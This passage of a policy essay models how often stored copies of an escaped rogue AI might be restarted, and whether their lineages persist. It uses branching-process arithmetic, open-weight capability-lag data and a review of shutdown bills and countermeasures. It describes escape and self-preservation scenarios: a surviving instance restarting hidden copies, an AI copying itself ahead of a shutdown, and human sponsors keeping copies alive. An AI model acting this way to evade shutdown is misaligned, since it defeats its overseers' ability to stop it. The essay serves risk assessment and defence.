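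Suppose that 20 of the 200 copies sit in online storage, and that one surviving instance has their locations and working passwords. Human finders would restart one of those 20 copies about once in fifty years (20 × 2% × 5% = 0.02 a year). The surviving instance already knows where the copies are, so the 2% chance of finding each one becomes 100% on the first day. If it starts half of them, there would be ten restarts, possibly within a week.

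Ten is a high estimate for a large model. Ten eight-chip servers would cost at least $220,000 a month at the lowest rent Peterson found, and the AI would have to earn the money or take over somebody else's machines. In laboratory tests, agents have started smaller models on other computers, but researchers had told them to do so and had planted the weaknesses the agents exploited. The AI would run short of machines long before it ran short of copies, so deleting 19 of the 20 stored copies would hardly slow it down.

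How much all this adds depends on the chance that the takedown missed such an instance:

expected restarts in the first year = 0.2 + (chance of a surviving instance × 10)

A 2% chance of a surviving instance is enough to double the expected number of restarts, and a 10% chance multiplies it by six. But the restarts carried out by a surviving instance would happen together or not at all. With a 10% chance of a survivor, there is a 90% chance that no instance is left to restart the copies, in which case only people who find them could do so.

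A person could set off the same series of restarts by restarting a copy from a drive that also held the AI's old notes and working passwords.

### Whether a restarted copy lasts

The 5% chance of establishment was an assumption. A branching process, a type of mathematical model, can help explain where such a number might come from. Francis Galton and Henry Watson used this model in the 1870s to study why family names die out, and biologists now use it to study the early spread of diseases.

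Let R be the average number of new copies that each running copy starts on other machines before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, and the line of copies dies out. With an R of 0.8, one restarted copy has on average about 0.1 descendants in the tenth generation. The line also dies out when R is exactly 1, unless every copy starts exactly one new copy. When R is above 1, the line may grow without limit, or it may die out early by chance.

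That luck can be quantified by assuming that each running copy either sets up one more successor or is shut down by investigators, with the same odds after every success. The number of successors then follows a geometric distribution. With an R of 1.2, the copy has a 55% chance (1.2 ÷ 2.2) of setting up another successor each time and a 45% chance of being shut down first.

Let q be the chance that the whole line descended from one copy eventually dies out. If the copy loses the first round, the line is over. If it wins, there are two running copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has a probability of q². So

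q = 1 ÷ (1 + R) + [R ÷ (1 + R)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1 ÷ R. When R is above 1, the second is correct, so the line lasts with probability 1 − 1 ÷ R. If R is 1.2, one restart has a 1/6 chance of lasting. With ten independent restarts, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%.

| Average successors per copy (R) | One restart lasts | At least one of ten restarts lasts |
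|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | 5% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |

A 5% chance of establishment thus corresponds to an R of about 1.05, barely enough for the line to survive. If R were 1.2, the chance of a lasting revival from the 200 copies within ten years would rise from 10% to 28%. R therefore matters much more than the number of copies, but there is no good evidence about its value outside a laboratory.

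Investigators might not learn R from the first few restarts either. At an R of 1.2, 45% of restarted copies leave no successor, and 58% of the time, three restarted copies in a row would all eventually die out, along with any successors. A government could easily conclude, wrongly, from three such failures that the AI was incapable of lasting.

The figure of 1/6 also depends on how evenly the successors are spread among the copies. With a Poisson distribution, which is more even than the geometric one, the chance at the same R would be 31%. The chance would be lower than 1/6 if nearly all copies left no successors and a very few left dozens.

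As with finders' willingness, the ten restarts may not be independent, because they involve the same AI facing much the same defences. If R is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.6, the average is still 1.2 and a single restart lasts 19% of the time. But the chance that at least one of ten lasts falls from 84% to 50%, because none can last if R is 0.8. The defenders would also learn from each restart, which should lower R over time. Eventually R has to fall anyway, because the copies will run short of machines they can use.

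Gruetzemacher describes two situations that a restarted copy might be in. The first is the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a highly capable AI gets free, when it still depends on computers that authorities can identify and has no spare ones. A large copy on one rented server is in much the same position, since a single phone call to the hosting company could get it shut down. The second is a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and household devices, which is hard to eradicate because there are so many agents and they keep copying themselves. A small stored copy would have a better chance than a large one of becoming such a swarm because it can run almost anywhere, but it would also be less able to do serious harm.

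A line of copies can still do damage before it dies out. When R is below 1, one restart leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) running copies in total, including the restarted one. That is 5 copies when R is 0.8 and 20 when R is 0.95.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a copy with a human sponsor, who can keep it running even if R is zero. A scavenger who profits from the copy has good reason to do so. A sponsor can also replace copies as fast as investigators shut them down. Suppose a sponsor starts one new copy a month, each copy runs for a month, and R is 0.8. On average, five copies will then be running at any time for as long as the sponsor continues. The population would die out soon after the sponsor's arrest, so the police would do better to look for the sponsor than for the copies.

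### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

If people want the copy only because it is a capable model, the risk it adds depends on what other models they could download. If the rogue AI was a frontier model (one of the most capable in the world), it would offer capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere until an open-weight model caught up. Several groups estimated in 2026 how long that takes.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI calculated the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap grows to six months if the open-weight model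 has to score strictly higher than the earlier model, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, estimates the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

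The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a separate set of private tests to argue that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than any earlier model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American models. AISI and CAISI together tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin at turning flaws in the Chrome browser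 into working attacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, also objects that the standard tests run every model in the same simple setup instead of the harness it had in training, so the results may not show what either kind of model can do in practice.

Six months therefore seems a fair guess at the lag, and a year a cautious one. How much of that is left when somebody finds a stolen copy depends on when the theft happened:

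months of advantage left = lag + months from the theft to the model's release − months since the theft

If an AI escaped two months before its release date and open-weight models caught up with it six months after that date, a copy found three months after the escape would stay ahead of them for another five months. Someone who found a copy a year after the escape could download an equally good model for free. A rogue AI that began as an open-weight model never had this advantage.

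Finders would restart copies slowly compared with how quickly the advantage fades. At 0.2 restarts a year, only 0.1 would be expected in the first six months, or 5% of the ten-year total. If the advantage lasts a year, the share is 10%. The true share could be higher because interest would presumably be strongest at the beginning, but copies on forgotten drives would mostly turn up long after the advantage had gone.

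Fewer people should then be willing to run the copy once it loses that advantage. Suppose that four out of five willing finders only want a better model and lose interest after six months. The remaining fifth want this particular AI, or run it without knowing what it is. The restart rate then falls from 0.2 to 0.04 a year, which lowers the chance of at least one restart in ten years from 86% to 38%.

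The substitutes are also cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. At 46 cents per million tokens, a criminal would have to use between 48 and 135 billion tokens a month before renting an eight-chip server for a private copy became cheaper. The substitutes can also be very capable. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

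This assumes that companies keep publishing strong models. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. If publishers waited longer, or stopped, a stolen copy would keep its advantage for longer and be worth more effort to find. That is a weak reason to publish dangerous models, since AISI points out that nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

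The lag only measures ability, however. A tendency to escape or to deceive does not wear off as a copy ages.

### Laws and bills

Governments could try to lower each factor in the model. Some of the laws they would need already exist, though legislators wrote them for other purposes.

Websites have removed links to leaked models many times after receiving copyright notices, so fewer people come across a copy. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, possession can also be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for someone who knowingly has a stolen trade secret, intends it to benefit somebody other than the owner economically, and knows that this will hurt the owner. A scavenger selling access to a stolen model would probably meet that test, but a sympathizer hiding a drive out of pity probably would not, because nobody makes money from it. A court might also find that weights on a public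 file-sharing network are no longer a secret.

The bill people mention most often on this subject is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is not law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

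The bill would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, cut off users and shut the systems down. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed. The incidents the bill lists include sabotage of a shutdown, an AI gaining access to its own weights without permission, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

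The bill would cover hardly any restarters. It applies to a company only if it offers the system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to train it. It exempts anyone who runs a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, which almost explicitly excludes hobbyists and sympathizers. A scavenger with one server is far too small to meet the thresholds. The bill contains no penalty for possessing weights and no duty to look for stray copies. The department could widen the definitions each year, taking into account how a model's weights become available, but the exemption for non-commercial use is written into the bill itself.

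A shutdown order would guarantee that one copy survives, because the company would have to preserve the weights. Adding one copy to 200 others would raise the restart rate by half a percent if it were as easy to find and run as they are. A guarded copy should be much harder to find and run, so it should raise the rate by less.

The bill might also not cover the original escape, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also raises the possibility that an AI that expects a shutdown might copy itself elsewhere first. The company's switch would then stop the AI on the company's own servers but not the copies elsewhere.

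ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two other proposals from September 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards agency, NIST, write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Arguing for it, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that nobody can see the agents loose on networks or verify who built them. Better ways of identifying agents could help a hosting company notice a restarted copy. The second proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, is another shutdown bill, which the Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced in the House. An attempt to hurry a separate bill of the same name through the Senate failed. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that switching off an AI would first require finding it everywhere, from data centres to laptops.

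### Surrender, hosting checks and faster shutdown

A new law could make it a crime to keep or run the weights of an AI that a court or regulator had declared rogue. The law would deter some of the people who know they have the weights. But it could also discourage a technician who finds a strange file on an old drive from telling anyone, because that would mean admitting to an offence.

Police forces deal with a similar problem by letting people hand in illegal guns without punishment, and Australia has had a permanent amnesty of this kind since 2021. Unlike a gun owner, someone who hands over a drive can keep another copy of the file. The people who come forward would also tend to be those least likely to run it. If holders surrendered 60 of the 200 copies, the chance of a restart in ten years would fall from 86% to 75% at best, and by less if the remaining holders were keener to run theirs.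 The main benefit might be that surrendered drives would help investigators work out how the copies had spread.

Checks by cloud companies would affect only people who need to rent a machine. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train a large AI model. Even in full force, such a rule would not flag someone who rents one server to run a finished model. A company that runs models for customers could compare the weights it loads with those of the rogue AI, but one that only rents out machines would have to search its customers' private files to do this. If three quarters of restarters needed to rent and the checks stopped a third of those, the rate of restarts would fall by a quarter, to 0.15 a year, and the chance of a restart within ten years would fall to 78%.

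After a takedown that cut off whole data centres, the operators would also have to avoid restarting the AI when they restored power. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres could start in a special safe mode and stay in it until someone verified that the threat was gone. This would guard against automatic restarts, and unlike the search for old drives, it involves machines in known locations.

| Measure | What it lowers | Status in late 2026 |
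|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices to websites | number of people who find a copy | existing law |
| Penalty for possessing a stolen trade secret | finders' willingness, mainly scavengers' | existing US law, with conditions about profit and secrecy |
| Penalty for possessing or running a rogue AI's weights | finders' willingness | not part of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Surrender without punishment | number of copies | not part of the AI Kill Switch Act |
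| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | access to hardware | US government proposal of January 2024 |
| Power to order large AI companies to shut a system down | the original running population | AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in committee |

Shutting restarted copies down faster could do more than any of these measures, because it lowers R:

R = successors per week × weeks until shutdown

If a restarted copy sets up 0.3 successors a week and investigators take four weeks to shut a copy down, R is 1.2 and one restart in six lasts. If investigators took three weeks instead, R would be 0.9 and no restart would last without a sponsor. Cutting the number of stored copies by the same proportion, from 200 to 150, would still leave 1.5 expected restarts in ten years, each with a one-in-six chance of lasting.

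Faster shutdown depends on the hardware's owner noticing a problem or responding the same day someone reports one. Most of the hosting firms a restarter would be likely to use are far too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover. A sponsor who loses one server can rent another under a different name, so investigators have to find out who is paying.
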